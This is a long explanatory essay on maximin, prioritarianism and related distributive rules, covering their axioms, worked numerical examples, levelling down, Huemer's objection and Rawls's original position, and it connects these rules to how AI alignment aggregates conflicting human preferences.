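# Priority to the worst-off as a measure of good outcomes: maximin, prioritarianism and AI alignment

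## What do maximin and prioritarianism say?

Maximin and prioritarianism are two rules for comparing outcomes by how well people fare in them. Under maximin, the best outcome is the one whose worst-off member is best off. Under prioritarianism, everyone's gains count, but a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Both rules compete with utilitarianism, the view that the better outcome is the one with more total well-being. Maximin is usually associated with the philosopher John Rawls, although his "difference principle" is a rule for social and economic inequalities, not a ranking of whole outcomes. Prioritarianism became prominent in philosophy through a 1991 lecture by Derek Parfit, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025). Economists had used similar weighted sums of well-being since the 1970s.

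Artificial intelligence has made the subject practical. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) argues that once an AI system's decisions affect more than one person, aligning it with human preferences becomes a problem of social choice, because somebody has to decide how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. Its framework allows for both maximising the sum and protecting the worst-off. Developers make this choice even if they never consider it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train the model towards responses that a learned score rates highly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the raters disagree, fitting one score to all of them fixes the trade-offs between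 them without anyone stating those trade-offs. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, held that the task for theorists is to find fair principles that people with differing moral beliefs could endorse. To judge whether maximin or prioritarianism could be such a principle, we first need to know exactly what each requires.

### Outcomes as lists

An outcome is a complete way things could turn out. To rank outcomes, theorists reduce each one to a list of numbers, one for each person. Each number is a well-being level, which measures how well that person's life as a whole goes for them. In the outcome (3, 9), the first person has level 3 and the second has level 9. We assume for now that the same people exist in every outcome and that nobody is unsure what will happen.

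Levels of well-being already reflect the fact that a hundred dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Prioritarians give extra weight to the worse off on top of that.

A list of this kind leaves out everything except individuals' well-being. In *Prioritarianism*, Arneson imagines the Grand Canyon surviving after all animal life on Earth has gone, with no visitor ever to see it. If outcomes are judged by such a list, the canyon's survival adds no value, which some people will think is wrong. All the rules below share this feature, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them to another.

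### The rules

Let w₁, w₂, …, wₙ stand for the levels of n people. The utilitarian score of an outcome is the sum w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.

The maximin score is the smallest number in the list. Many outcomes therefore tie. For example, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 64, 81, 100) both score 1. Leximin breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off people in each outcome, then the third, and so on until there is a difference. To apply either rule, one needs to know who is better off than whom, but not by how much.

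The prioritarian score is g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ), where g is a transformation function that always rises, but less and less steeply (it is strictly increasing and strictly concave). If g is the square root, for example, giving three units of well-being to someone at level 1 adds 1 to the score. The same three units given to someone at level 81 still add to the score, but only about 0.17. Any function with this shape qualifies, so prioritarianism is a family of rankings, and two prioritarians with different functions can disagree about a case.

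Rank-weighted rules, which economists call generalized Gini rules, also favour the worse off. They put people's levels in order, multiply the lowest by the largest weight, the next lowest by a smaller weight and so on, and then add the results. The weight depends on a person's place in the order, whereas a prioritarian weight depends only on the person's own level and would be the same if nobody else existed.

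Sufficientism relies on a threshold, a level of well-being that counts as enough. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats everybody above the threshold as if they were exactly at it, applies a function like g to each person's well-being, and adds the results. The outcome with the higher total is better. Well-being above the threshold matters only when two outcomes tie on this total, and it is then summed without weighting.

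An example with four people shows how far the rules can come apart.

| Outcome | Levels | Sum | Sum of square roots | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 64, 81, 100) | **246** | 28 | 1 |
| B | (25, 49, 64, 81) | 219 | **29** | 25 |
| C | (36, 36, 49, 49) | 170 | 26 | **36** |

A utilitarian chooses A, a prioritarian who uses the square root chooses B, and a follower of maximin or leximin chooses C. Moving from B to C gives the worst-off person 11 more units, while the other three lose 13, 15 and 32. Maximin gives those losses no weight, and would give them none even if a million people bore them, as long as nobody ended up as low as 25. The priority that prioritarians give to the worse off can be quite mild. The square-root prioritarian ranks C last, below an outcome in which one person has almost nothing.

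The results of the remaining two rules depend on their settings. A beats B by 458 to 456 with rank weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, but B wins comfortably with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. A sufficientist who also uses the square root favours C with a threshold of 36 and B with a threshold of 64.

### Five principles for testing the rules

People's intuitions about A, B and C will differ, so theorists also test the rules against general principles, or axioms.

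Maximin violates strong Pareto, the principle that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. If four people start at (1, 1, 1, 1) and three of them rise to 64, 81 and 100, the outcome is no better under maximin, because the first person is still at 1. Maximin does satisfy weak Pareto, which *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) formulates as requiring only that a change that benefits everyone be an improvement. Maximin's violation of strong Pareto is a good reason to treat leximin as the more serious version of the idea.

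Anonymity requires that it make no difference which person holds which level, so (3, 9) and (9, 3) are equally good. Every rule here satisfies it.

The Pigou-Dalton principle concerns transfers. If a fixed amount of well-being moves from a better-off to a worse-off person, so that the gap between them shrinks and nobody else's level changes, the outcome has improved. The encyclopedia's example is the step from (10, 2, 25, 5) to (7, 5, 25, 5), where the first person gives three units to the second. Both lists add up to 42, so a utilitarian has no reason to prefer the second. Under maximin this particular transfer is an improvement, but a transfer between two people who are both better off than the worst-off person would leave the score where it was. Sufficientism fails when both people stay above the threshold. (Some writers use a weaker version, in which a transfer must merely not make things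 worse, and even utilitarianism passes that.)

Separability is the principle that the levels of people whom a choice does not affect make no difference to which outcome is better. Rank weighting violates it, as outcomes A and B show. By anonymity, we can rewrite B as (25, 64, 81, 49), so that the two people in the middle have 64 and 81 in both outcomes and the choice is between (1, 100) and (25, 49) for the other two. With rank weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, A came out narrowly ahead. If the two unaffected people have 10 each instead, B comes out ahead by 169 to 154, although nothing has changed for the other two. Maximin also violates separability, because A and B tie if one of the unaffected people is at level 0. An egalitarian, who thinks inequality bad in itself, may not mind these results, because on that view people's positions relative to one another matter.

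Continuity requires that if one outcome is better than another, it remains better after any sufficiently small change in people's levels. *Utils and Shmutils* (Nebel 2021) shows how leximin violates this. Under leximin, (1, 3) is better than (1, 2), but taking any amount from the first person in (1, 3), however small, makes it worse than (1, 2). Maximin satisfies continuity because a small change in people's levels can only make a small change in the lowest one. Sufficientism violates it for much the same reason as leximin, with the reversal occurring at the threshold.

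The same problem affects attempts to combine the rules. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) includes a hybrid that follows maximin until the worst-off person reaches a threshold, then ranks outcomes by total well-being. If the threshold is 25, B beats C by 219 to 170. But if B's worst-off person had a hundredth of a unit less, B would fall below the threshold, maximin would decide the comparison, and C would win. The paper has to relax the usual continuity axiom to allow such rules.

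The table collects the results. Nebel and the encyclopedia between them supply every row but maximin's, which follows from its definition.

| Rule | Strong Pareto | Anonymity | Pigou-Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prioritarianism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
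| Rank-weighted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sufficientism | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Prioritarianism is the only row without a "No". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more general result: any ranking based on well-being alone that satisfies all five principles must be prioritarian. Anyone who rejects prioritarianism must therefore reject either at least one of these principles or the reduction of outcomes to lists of well-being levels. Utilitarians, for example, reject Pigou-Dalton.

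Continuity is perhaps the weakest of the five premises. The encyclopedia entry concedes that it prompts no strong intuitions either way, and defends it mainly by objecting that leximin lets a trivial loss to one person outweigh large gains to any number of people who are slightly better off than that person. But a rule can violate continuity without being that extreme. For example, it could rank outcomes by a prioritarian sum and break exact ties with a second prioritarian sum that uses a different function. The objection to leximin therefore does not establish continuity by itself, and the formal result is only as well supported as each principle it assumes.

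### The Atkinson family

The axioms fix the general shape of g and leave its steepness open. Most applied work uses a family of functions named after the economist Anthony Atkinson:

g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or g(w) = log w when γ = 1.

γ is the priority parameter. At γ = 0 the function is w, and the rule is utilitarianism. At γ = ½ the function is twice the square root of w, which gives the same ranking as the square root. A small gain to someone at level w has weight w^(−γ). A small gain to a person at level 25 therefore has twice the weight of the same gain to a person at level 100 when γ is ½, four times the weight when γ is 1, and sixteen times when γ is 2.

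In Arneson's example, Dolores is mentally ill and often homeless and has a lifetime well-being of 800, while Felicity is rich and happy and has 10,000. A bowl of ice cream would give Dolores one unit of well-being and Felicity three, and Arneson thinks Dolores should get it. At γ = ½, one unit for Dolores has about 3.5 times the weight of one unit for Felicity, so it slightly outweighs Felicity's three. At γ = 0.4, the ratio is about 2.7, so the ice cream goes to Felicity.

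Raising γ also changes which outcome ranks first in the earlier example. A ranks first until γ reaches about 0.37, then B until just below 3, and then C. The reason is easiest to see when γ is above 1, because the score is then a sum of penalties that grow very fast as levels fall. At γ = 11, the penalty for a person at level 25 is about 38 times that for a person at 36, and the other people hardly matter. If two outcomes have the same lowest level, those two penalties cancel and the next lowest level decides. This is why very large values of γ lead towards leximin rather than maximin, as Adler and Treich (2015) note in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*. The formula does not settle which value of γ is right, which is a moral question.

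This family is attractive because its rankings do not depend on the unit of well-being. Nobody knows of a natural unit, so a ranking should not change when every number in it doubles. Adler and Treich point out that the Atkinson rules are the only prioritarian rules with this property. Moving the zero point can still change the ranking. Adding 100 to every level in A and B leaves the utilitarian order unchanged, but the square roots now sum to about 50.5 for A and 49.6 for B, so A overtakes B. Anyone who uses the Atkinson formula must therefore make a further moral choice about which life counts as zero.

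The formula also works only for levels above zero, which Nebel thinks is fatal to it. On a common view, zero marks a life that is neither worth living nor worth not living, and a life of unrelieved suffering falls below it. At γ = ½ such a life has no score, because negative numbers have no real square root. At γ = ⅔ it has a score, but the curve bends the other way below zero, so taking well-being from the worse off of two miserable people and giving it to the other counts as an improvement. At γ = 3 the score rises when a miserable life becomes more miserable. Zero could instead be set at the worst possible life, but Nebel doubts that there is one, because however bad a life is, a worse one seems possible.

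Other transformation functions, such as −e^(−kw) with k positive, can handle negative levels. This function gives the same ranking wherever the zero lies, but a change of unit can alter the ranking. Nebel proves that no prioritarian rule can both cover lives on either side of zero and be immune to a change of unit. He would give up the immunity rather than the priority view. The Atkinson formula remains convenient where every life in question is clearly worth living, but that restriction is serious for a general account of good outcomes.

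### Better outcomes and right actions

All of these rules rank outcomes, but a ranking alone is not a theory of what anyone should do. It becomes one when combined with consequentialism, the view that the right choice is always the one with the best outcome. A prioritarian can accept or reject that view. Suppose the only way to get from A to B is to break a solemn promise to the best-off person. A prioritarian who believes that promises bind can agree that B is the better outcome and still hold that nobody may break the promise to bring it about. Nebel observes that one can reject consequentialism and still think that the comparison of outcomes sometimes bears on what one ought to do.

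A document that Anthropic has published for its AI model Claude combines weighing with fixed limits. For most decisions, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh harms and benefits by judgement, without a formula, considering how many people a harm would reach, how severe it would be and how vulnerable they are. The document also lists a few "hard constraints" that no benefit can outweigh, among them never giving serious help to people who seek weapons capable of mass casualties. These constraints restrict only Claude's own actions, so it must not assist such an attack but has no standing instruction to prevent every attack by others. Anthropic acknowledges that this will have unattractive results in rare cases, and accepts them for the sake of predictability.

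Maximin and prioritarianism rank outcomes without regard to how they came about, so neither contains anything like a hard constraint. An AI system built to bring about the outcome that prioritarianism ranks highest would combine prioritarianism with consequentialism, the separate view that one should do whatever leads to the best outcome. Someone appalled by the system's methods might object only to the consequentialism.

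## Why would a benefit matter more when it goes to someone worse off?

The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined having two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Nagel held that helping the disabled child is still more urgent, and that choosing the city would be an egalitarian decision. Parfit (1997) assigned numbers to this choice in *Equality and Priority*.

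| Move to | Healthy child | Disabled child | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

Each unit is an equal benefit, so rising from 9 to 10 does a person as much good as rising from 99 to 100. A utilitarian would move to the suburb, because five units for one child outweigh one unit for the other. Parfit doubted that equality was Nagel's real reason for favouring the city. He suspected that even Nagel would think treatment just as urgent if the disabled child had no siblings. On what Parfit called the Priority View, "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are", whether or not anyone else is better off. People at high altitude find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, on this view, a benefit to the disabled child has extra weight because of that child's absolute level, not the gap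 between the children.

This priority has limits, since a large enough benefit to the better off can outweigh a small one to the worse off. A prioritarian who uses the square root would choose the suburb, which scores 8 against about 7.6 for the city. With the Atkinson formula, the city scores higher only once the priority parameter γ reaches about 1.9. Parfit warned that the figures suggest a misleading precision, so the exact threshold matters little, but one can accept the Priority View and still move to the suburb.

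Egalitarians and prioritarians often favor the same outcome. Suppose the Atlantic divides the world's population into two halves, and neither knows that the other exists. Either one half has a well-being level of 100 and the other 200, or everyone is at 145. Many would prefer the equal world, although its average is lower. An egalitarian can explain this preference by holding that inequality is bad even between people who have no contact, and a prioritarian by giving the worse-off half's gains of 45 more weight than the better-off half's losses of 55. Someone who objects to inequality only where a person has acted unjustly cannot explain it, because nobody here has done anything wrong.

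The overlap extends beyond single cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem that any prioritarian ranking can be rewritten as total well-being minus a penalty for inequality. For example, if a prioritarian values each person's well-being at its square root, an outcome with two people at levels 1 and 9 is exactly as good as one with both at 4. The first outcome contains 10 units of well-being and the second contains 8, so an egalitarian could reach the same ranking by treating the 2-unit difference as the penalty for inequality. If egalitarians and prioritarians can agree on every ranking, their dispute must be about the reasons for those rankings.

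### Levelling down

If inequality is bad in itself, a natural disaster that makes the better off as badly off as everyone else improves the world in one respect, even though it benefits nobody. Parfit called this the levelling down objection, and gave a more extreme case in which somebody destroys the eyes of the sighted without helping the blind.

Egalitarians need not approve of this overall. Most of them also care about how much well-being there is, and those whom Parfit called moderates hold that levelling down always makes things worse on balance. A moderate can still care a lot about equality, and may prefer everyone at 100 to half at 70 and half at 200, even though the second outcome contains much more well-being. But moderates must still say that the blinding is good in one way. Parfit (2012) argued in *Another Defence of the Priority View* that this counts against their view, because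 a theory can be wrong about which facts make an outcome better even if its overall verdicts are right.

Prioritarians say they avoid the levelling-down objection because, on their view, an outcome can gain value only if somebody is better off, and levelling down makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Utilitarians can give the same answer, so the objection is a reason to prefer priority to equality, but not to prefer priority to the plain sum of well-being. Under maximin, the blinding is neither good nor bad as long as the lowest level of well-being stays the same, because the maximin score depends only on that level.

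Ingmar Persson and Campbell Brown have argued that prioritarians do not escape the levelling down objection. Persson pointed out that levelling down removes benefits from the best off, where they have the lowest moral value, and so raises the average moral value of the benefits that remain. Weber (2014), in the survey article *Prioritarianism*, replies that prioritarians do not care about this average, just as they would not care if levelling down raised people's average height.

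Brown's argument is harder to answer. On Brown's analysis, one outcome is better than another in respect of equality if its greater equality would make it better overall when there was no other relevant difference between them. Prioritarians prefer the more equal of two outcomes with the same total well-being, so they too should agree that levelling down is better in respect of equality. Weber answers that equality has no value of its own for a prioritarian, so the levelled-down outcome is not better in prioritarian terms. This answer depends on separating a view's reasons for ranking outcomes from the rankings themselves. But anyone who presses the levelling-down objection against moderate egalitarians already relies on that separation, since moderate egalitarians also rank the levelled-down outcome lower.

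A careless definition of priority would, however, again count levelling down as an improvement. Weber shows that this can happen through a series of steps. Suppose three people start at (20, 10, 10), and each person's whole gain or loss is multiplied by a weight that depends on their starting level, say one divided by its square. Moving to (10, 8, 20) then counts as an improvement, with a net score of +0.055, and moving from there to (10, 10, 10) counts as another, at about +0.006. After both moves, one person has lost ten units and nobody has gained. The transformation function g prevents this by weighting each unit at the level where it falls, so a rise from 10 to 20 and a fall back to 10 cancel exactly.

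The philosopher Larry Temkin defends egalitarianism by attacking an assumption he finds behind the levelling down objection. People who are sure that the blinding is in no way good presumably think so because it is good for nobody, and they assume that an outcome cannot be better or worse in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone. Temkin rejects this person-affecting principle, partly because of the non-identity problem. A woman can conceive now and have a child whose life will be barely worth living, or wait two months and have a different child, who will be happy. Her choice affects nobody else. Conceiving now seems to lead to a worse outcome, yet it is worse for nobody, because the child she has gets a life worth living and the happy child never exists. If the outcome is worse, the person-affecting principle is false and cannot support the levelling down objection.

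One of the two main prioritarian replies, from Nils Holtug, widens the principle to take account of whoever would exist in either outcome. If the woman waits, existing is better for the happy child than never existing, so the principle no longer prevents us from calling the other outcome worse. The wider principle still condemns levelling down. This reply assumes that existence can be better for someone than never existing, which many philosophers deny, and Temkin also questions the wider principle in *Egalitarianism Defended*. Ramsay (2005), in *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan*, defends the original principle against a different set of supposed counterexamples, arguing that we can understand the value of freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights through their effects on persons, but not the value of equal outcomes.

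The other reply is that the objection does not depend on the principle. Parfit allowed that some outcomes might be better although they are better for nobody, for example because wrongdoers get the punishment they deserve. The objection requires only that there is nothing good about making everyone equally badly off, and one can find the blinding pointless without a general theory of why.

This seems the better reply, but the objection then rests on a judgement about the case itself, which not everyone shares. Temkin thinks a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is. Outside philosophy, Comerford (2023) notes in *Public preferences to trade off gains in total health for health equality* that a non-trivial group of respondents to health surveys choose as if an extra year of life for the most privileged made society worse off. Parfit considered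 the objection forceful but not decisive, and the replies on both sides support that verdict.

### Do the levels of unaffected people matter?

If only absolute levels count, then people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which outcome is better. This property is called separability. Temkin's asteroid case is meant as a counterexample. Space travellers can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose inhabitants would benefit from it. In one version, the inhabitants are much better off than people on every other planet, and in the other they are much worse off. Their own level and the amount they would gain are the same in both. Temkin thinks the travellers should be willing to make a larger personal sacrifice in the second version. For a prioritarian, the benefit has the same value in both. Temkin's *Equality, priority or what?* (2003) concludes that priority is no substitute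 for equality.

Prioritarians can agree that the cases differ but explain the difference another way. When the inhabitants are the best off, the travellers may be disappointed that they cannot send the asteroid to a planet that needs it more. That disappointment does not support Temkin's claim about sacrifice, so prioritarians have to reject the claim and hold that the travellers have equally strong reason to act in both versions.

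They can point to cases where the opposite intuition is at least as strong. Parfit's Egyptology argument began as an objection to average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the highest average well-being among everyone who ever lives. On that view, having a child might be wrong if the ancient Egyptians were so well off that the child would lower the average. Parfit replied that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children".

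The argument also works when the choice doesn't affect who exists. Rank-weighted rules violate separability, so a difference in how well off unaffected people are can reverse the ranking of two outcomes, even if those people died thousands of years ago. Defenders of these rules, such as Lara Buchak, must accept that archaeological findings about how well off ancient people were could settle which outcome is better when the choice affects only people alive today.

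An egalitarian might restrict the concern for equality to people who share a society, which would remove the Egyptians from the calculation. The utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Egalitarianism Is False*, objects that this could make it bad to admit immigrants who would benefit from coming, just because their arrival makes the society less equal. The restriction would also leave the egalitarian with no objection to inequality between Temkin's planets, or between a rich society and a destitute one.

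The essay then makes a similar complaint about prioritarianism. Prioritarians normally apply their weights to lifetime well-being, so how much it matters that someone enjoys a cake today depends on whether they will be happy at 83 and on pleasures from long ago that they have forgotten. If ancient Egypt is irrelevant, it is unclear why the remote past of one's own life is relevant.

One reply is that the essay conflates how good a benefit is for someone with how much it matters morally. The cake is just as good for the person who eats it, whatever happens at 83, and only the moral weight of that benefit changes. Considering a whole life is also less strange when more is at stake. If two patients are in equal pain and there is one dose of painkiller, many people would give it to the patient who has already had decades of misery. Forgotten pleasures remain an awkward case. A prioritarian could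 avoid it by weighting people's well-being at each moment, but then the patient's decades of misery wouldn't count either.

### Arguments from claims and from the value of benefits

So far the case for priority has consisted of judgements about examples. Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug have each tried to make a more systematic case.

Adler starts from the idea that, between any two outcomes, each person has a claim in favour of the one in which they are better off, and no claim if they are equally well off in both. Where only two people have claims and those claims conflict, the better outcome is the one supported by the stronger claim. Suppose Iris has a well-being level of 10 and Juan has a level of 2, and we could move three units from Iris to Juan. Each has three units at stake, so if a person's level of well-being affects the strength of their claim at all, Juan's claim must be stronger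 and the transfer is an improvement. The principle that such transfers are improvements is called the Pigou-Dalton principle, which prioritarians accept and utilitarians reject.

A utilitarian can accept nearly all of this but will deny that how well off a person is affects the strength of their claim, which on the utilitarian view depends only on the amount at stake. Iris and Juan then have equal claims, and the transfer makes the outcome neither better nor worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if we always favour whichever of two people has more at stake, and rank outcomes by well-being alone, we end up with utilitarianism. Adler's framework therefore gives prioritarians a way to state their view, but they already held its key premise, that a worse-off person has a stronger claim to the same benefit.

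Adler's defence of separability is more successful. Suppose somebody says that Juan's claim is weaker because people on another continent are even worse off. If their misery affects Juan's life, Juan's own level of well-being already reflects that effect. It is hard to see why their misery should also alter the strength of Juan's claim. Temkin would reply that Adler has misdescribed claims. For Temkin, people have complaints about how they fare compared with others in the same outcome, so those complaints depend on other people's levels. Adler's argument therefore assumes that a person's claim comes from the difference between two ways that person's own life could go.

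Holtug explains priority by what has value, without appealing to claims. On this account, value belongs to a compound state of affairs in which a person receives an increase in well-being and is at a certain level of well-being. The compound is more valuable when the increase is larger and when it occurs at a lower level. When three units pass from Iris to Juan, Iris falls from 10 to 7 and Juan rises from 2 to 5. The transfer is an improvement because the units are worth more at Juan's lower level.

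This account explains why levelling down is in no respect an improvement, since no compound of this kind comes into being when people only lose. But it assumes that an increase is worth more at a lower level, which utilitarians dispute. To yield the full prioritarian formula, it must also assume that the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of the compounds in it. Neither Adler nor Holtug derives priority from premises that a utilitarian would accept, so the case for priority depends largely on whether we should trust the intuition that a person's level matters.

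### Are we confusing well-being with money?

Money does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, and the same is true of nearly every other good. Perhaps people are so used to this pattern that they wrongly apply it to well-being too.

Greene and Baron (2001), in *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, tested this in two studies. Participants judged how desirable various distributions of money or life expectancy were, and differences at the top of the scale mattered less to them than differences at the bottom. They also rated the utility of each individual's outcome, then judged the distributions again with utility ratings in place of dollars or years. The ratings already took into account that the last dollar does less good than the first, so a consistent utilitarian would not discount the top of the scale a second time, but participants did, to an equivalent degree. In one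 experiment, people also avoided risk when the prizes of a gamble were in utility, much as they do with money.

Greene and Baron conclude that people overextend a sensible rule of thumb, and that this may explain a classic objection to utilitarian distributions. A prioritarian can reply that the Priority View recommends giving less weight to utility at the top, so the results would look similar if participants were simply prioritarians. But people's moral weights for utility had the same shape as their judgements about dollars and years, which would be a strange coincidence if they were prioritarians but is what we would expect if they applied one habit to any scale. People are also cautious with private gambles, which involve no conflict between better-off and worse-off people, so the priority we owe to the worse off is unlikely to explain that caution.

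Still, the participants may not have read the ratings as the researchers intended. Someone who doubts that 90 is as far above 80 as 20 is above 10 can reasonably give less weight to gains at the top of the scale. The experiments give us reason to distrust quick reactions to numbers on a scale, but they are weaker evidence about the considered view of philosophers such as Parfit, who stipulated that the units were equal benefits and still favoured the worse off.

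Bentham's Bulldog also argues that prioritarians who reject egalitarianism need to explain why it seems attractive, and that whatever explanation they give will probably undermine their own intuition too. But Parfit had already suggested that people who wanted a more equal distribution of wealth may have cared all along about the well-being of those with less, and misdescribed this as a concern for equality. If so, egalitarianism is attractive because it resembles the Priority View, and explaining its appeal this way does not discredit that view. Bentham's Bulldog's other main objection, that prioritarians sometimes favour prospects that are worse for everyone in expectation, concerns how they handle risk.

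### Huemer's three premises

In *Against Equality and Priority*, Huemer (2012) compares three worlds to try to show that priority conflicts with principles that are harder to give up.

| World | Who exists | Total (millions) | Average | Sum of square roots (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 101 | 101 | 101 | 10.0 |
| A+ | the same million at 102, another million at 1 | **103** | 51.5 | 11.1 |
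| B | everyone in A+, all at 50 | 100 | 50 | **14.1** |

A+ seems better than A. The original million people gain a unit each, and the extra people have lives that are just worth living, so everyone who would exist in either world has a self-interested reason to prefer A+. Huemer calls the principle behind this Weak Pareto. A seems better than B, since it has higher total and average welfare and neither world contains any inequality. Huemer calls this the Unrepugnant Premise. If "better than" is transitive, A+ must be better than B.

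That is the wrong result for a prioritarian. A+ and B contain the same people, and B gives 49 more units to each of the badly off and 52 fewer to each of the well off. Even a γ of 0.05 puts B ahead.

Few prioritarians will want to give up transitivity. Somebody who preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X would pay a little for each swap and end up where they started, with less money. Prioritarians who keep transitivity must reject one of the other premises, and which one depends on how they compare populations of different sizes. If we add up the square roots, B beats A, because two lives at 50 contribute more than one life at 101. That contradicts the Unrepugnant Premise. If we average them, A scores 10.0 and A+ only 5.5, which contradicts Weak Pareto. Averaging also brings back the problem with the ancient Egyptians.

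Huemer expects prioritarians to reject the Unrepugnant Premise, and says that rejecting it only because it conflicts with the Priority View begs the question. The premise is attractive in its own right, and it fits all eight of the theories of population ethics that Huemer surveys, none of which was designed to oppose the Priority View. This is a fair point about the premise, but prioritarians also find their own view attractive in its own right, so both sides must decide which of several plausible principles to abandon.

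Huemer's argument also relies on comparisons between populations of different sizes, which he concedes are notoriously puzzling. For that reason, he declines to refute egalitarianism with A and A+ alone. His conclusion about A+ and B concerns a fixed group of people, but he reaches it through two such comparisons. A prioritarian may reasonably be more confident that B is better than A+ than that both comparisons are correct, but must still say which one is wrong.

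To break the tie, Huemer recommends trusting intuitions that people share across political lines. He and Bentham's Bulldog both claim that the left finds equality and priority much more plausible than the right does. Huemer's evidence for how common the intuition is comes from informal surveys, which he says to treat with caution. About a third of the undergraduates surveyed thought inequality bad in itself.

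*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) has better data, although on a slightly different question. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues asked roughly 300 people in the UK to choose between a policy that would give everyone the same life satisfaction and one that would leave some people higher and others lower. Participants knew that the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose. Excluding choices that involved deaths, 87% were averse to inequality, and this aversion had a negligible correlation (−0.05) with their position on a left-right scale.

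These choices mix concern for others with concern for oneself, and a point of life satisfaction may not represent the same amount of well-being everywhere on the scale. But the same participants also made similar choices about their own medical treatment, which affected no one else. The median participant gave a step down about twice the weight of a step up in the medical choices, and about four times the weight in the choices about society. Self-interested caution and an uneven scale should affect both sets of answers, so neither easily explains the difference. Some of it may come from a reluctance to gamble with other people's lives, as Cooper and colleagues suggest. Their results count against the claim that left-wing politics produces the intuition, but do not rule out Greene and Baron's explanation, because people of any party can carry a habit over from money to well-being.

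## Would people choose to protect the worst-off if they did not know who they would be?

Cooper and colleagues asked people to choose a policy without telling them whether they would gain or lose from it. Philosophers use this kind of ignorance as a test of impartiality. Legal Theory Blog's *Legal Theory Lexicon* (2026) introduces the idea with a rule under which a defendant who loses pays for both sides' lawyers, but a plaintiff who loses pays only for their own. Plaintiffs may like this rule, but someone who did not know which side they would be on would have reason to object.

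The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment that extends this to a whole society. People choose principles for the society without knowing who in it they will be. They cannot favour themselves, so their choice has some claim to be fair. The two best-known users of the thought experiment disagreed about what people would choose. John Rawls argued that they would protect the least advantaged, while the economist John Harsanyi argued that they would maximise average well-being.

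### Rawls's original position

Rawls called his version of this choice the original position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the people in it know the general facts of economics, psychology and other sciences, but not their own class, race, gender, talents or values, or how rich their society is. They therefore try to secure "primary goods", which are useful for almost any plan of life. These include basic freedoms, opportunities, money and the social conditions that support self-respect.

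Rawls argued that they would choose two principles. The first guarantees everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions, and only if the inequalities work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. This last condition, called the difference principle, ranks strictly below the others, so a society may not restrict anyone's basic liberties to make the poor richer.

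The difference principle is much narrower than maximin. It applies to a society's basic institutions, such as its property law and economic system. It measures advantage in primary goods, so a rich person who is deeply unhappy does not count as one of the least advantaged. It also concerns a group rather than the single worst-off individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains that Rawls first identified the least advantaged with unskilled workers, or with people on half the median income. He later restricted the group to people who take full part in economic life, and left the care of those with serious disabilities to other principles. The person with the lowest well-being in a society may therefore fall outside the difference principle. It is also unclear whether the principle covers companies, including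 AI developers. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute over whether private corporations belong to a society's basic institutions.

*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, revised from the 1971 edition) begins the argument from equality. People behind the veil of ignorance cannot expect more than an equal share and have no reason to accept less, so equal division is the obvious first proposal. But some inequalities, such as higher pay for work that requires long training, could leave everyone better off. Rawls gives those who would gain least a veto, so any inequality has to benefit them too.

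A veto on departures from equality does not yet establish the difference principle. Suppose equal division gives two people 10 each, and the alternatives are (12, 30) and (15, 18). Both people do better under either alternative than under equal division, so the veto rules out neither, but the difference principle requires (15, 18).

Rawls compared the two principles to a cautious decision rule, also called maximin, under which a person chooses the option whose worst possible result is best. His illustration has three options, with gains and losses in hundreds of dollars.

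| Option | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Second | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Third | **−5** | 6 | 8 |

The rule selects the third option, where the largest possible loss is $500. If the three circumstances were equally likely, that option would bring in $300 on average, compared with about $433 for each of the others.

Rawls agreed that maximin is usually a bad way to decide. He thought it reasonable when the chooser has no sound basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst results of the other options. He thought the original position meets all three conditions to a high degree. People there choose once, for life, and a utilitarian society might suppress their religion if that made enough other people happier. The Stanford Encyclopedia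 of Philosophy adds that even someone who enjoys gambling has reason to be careful, because a gambler born into a repressive society might never get the chance to gamble.

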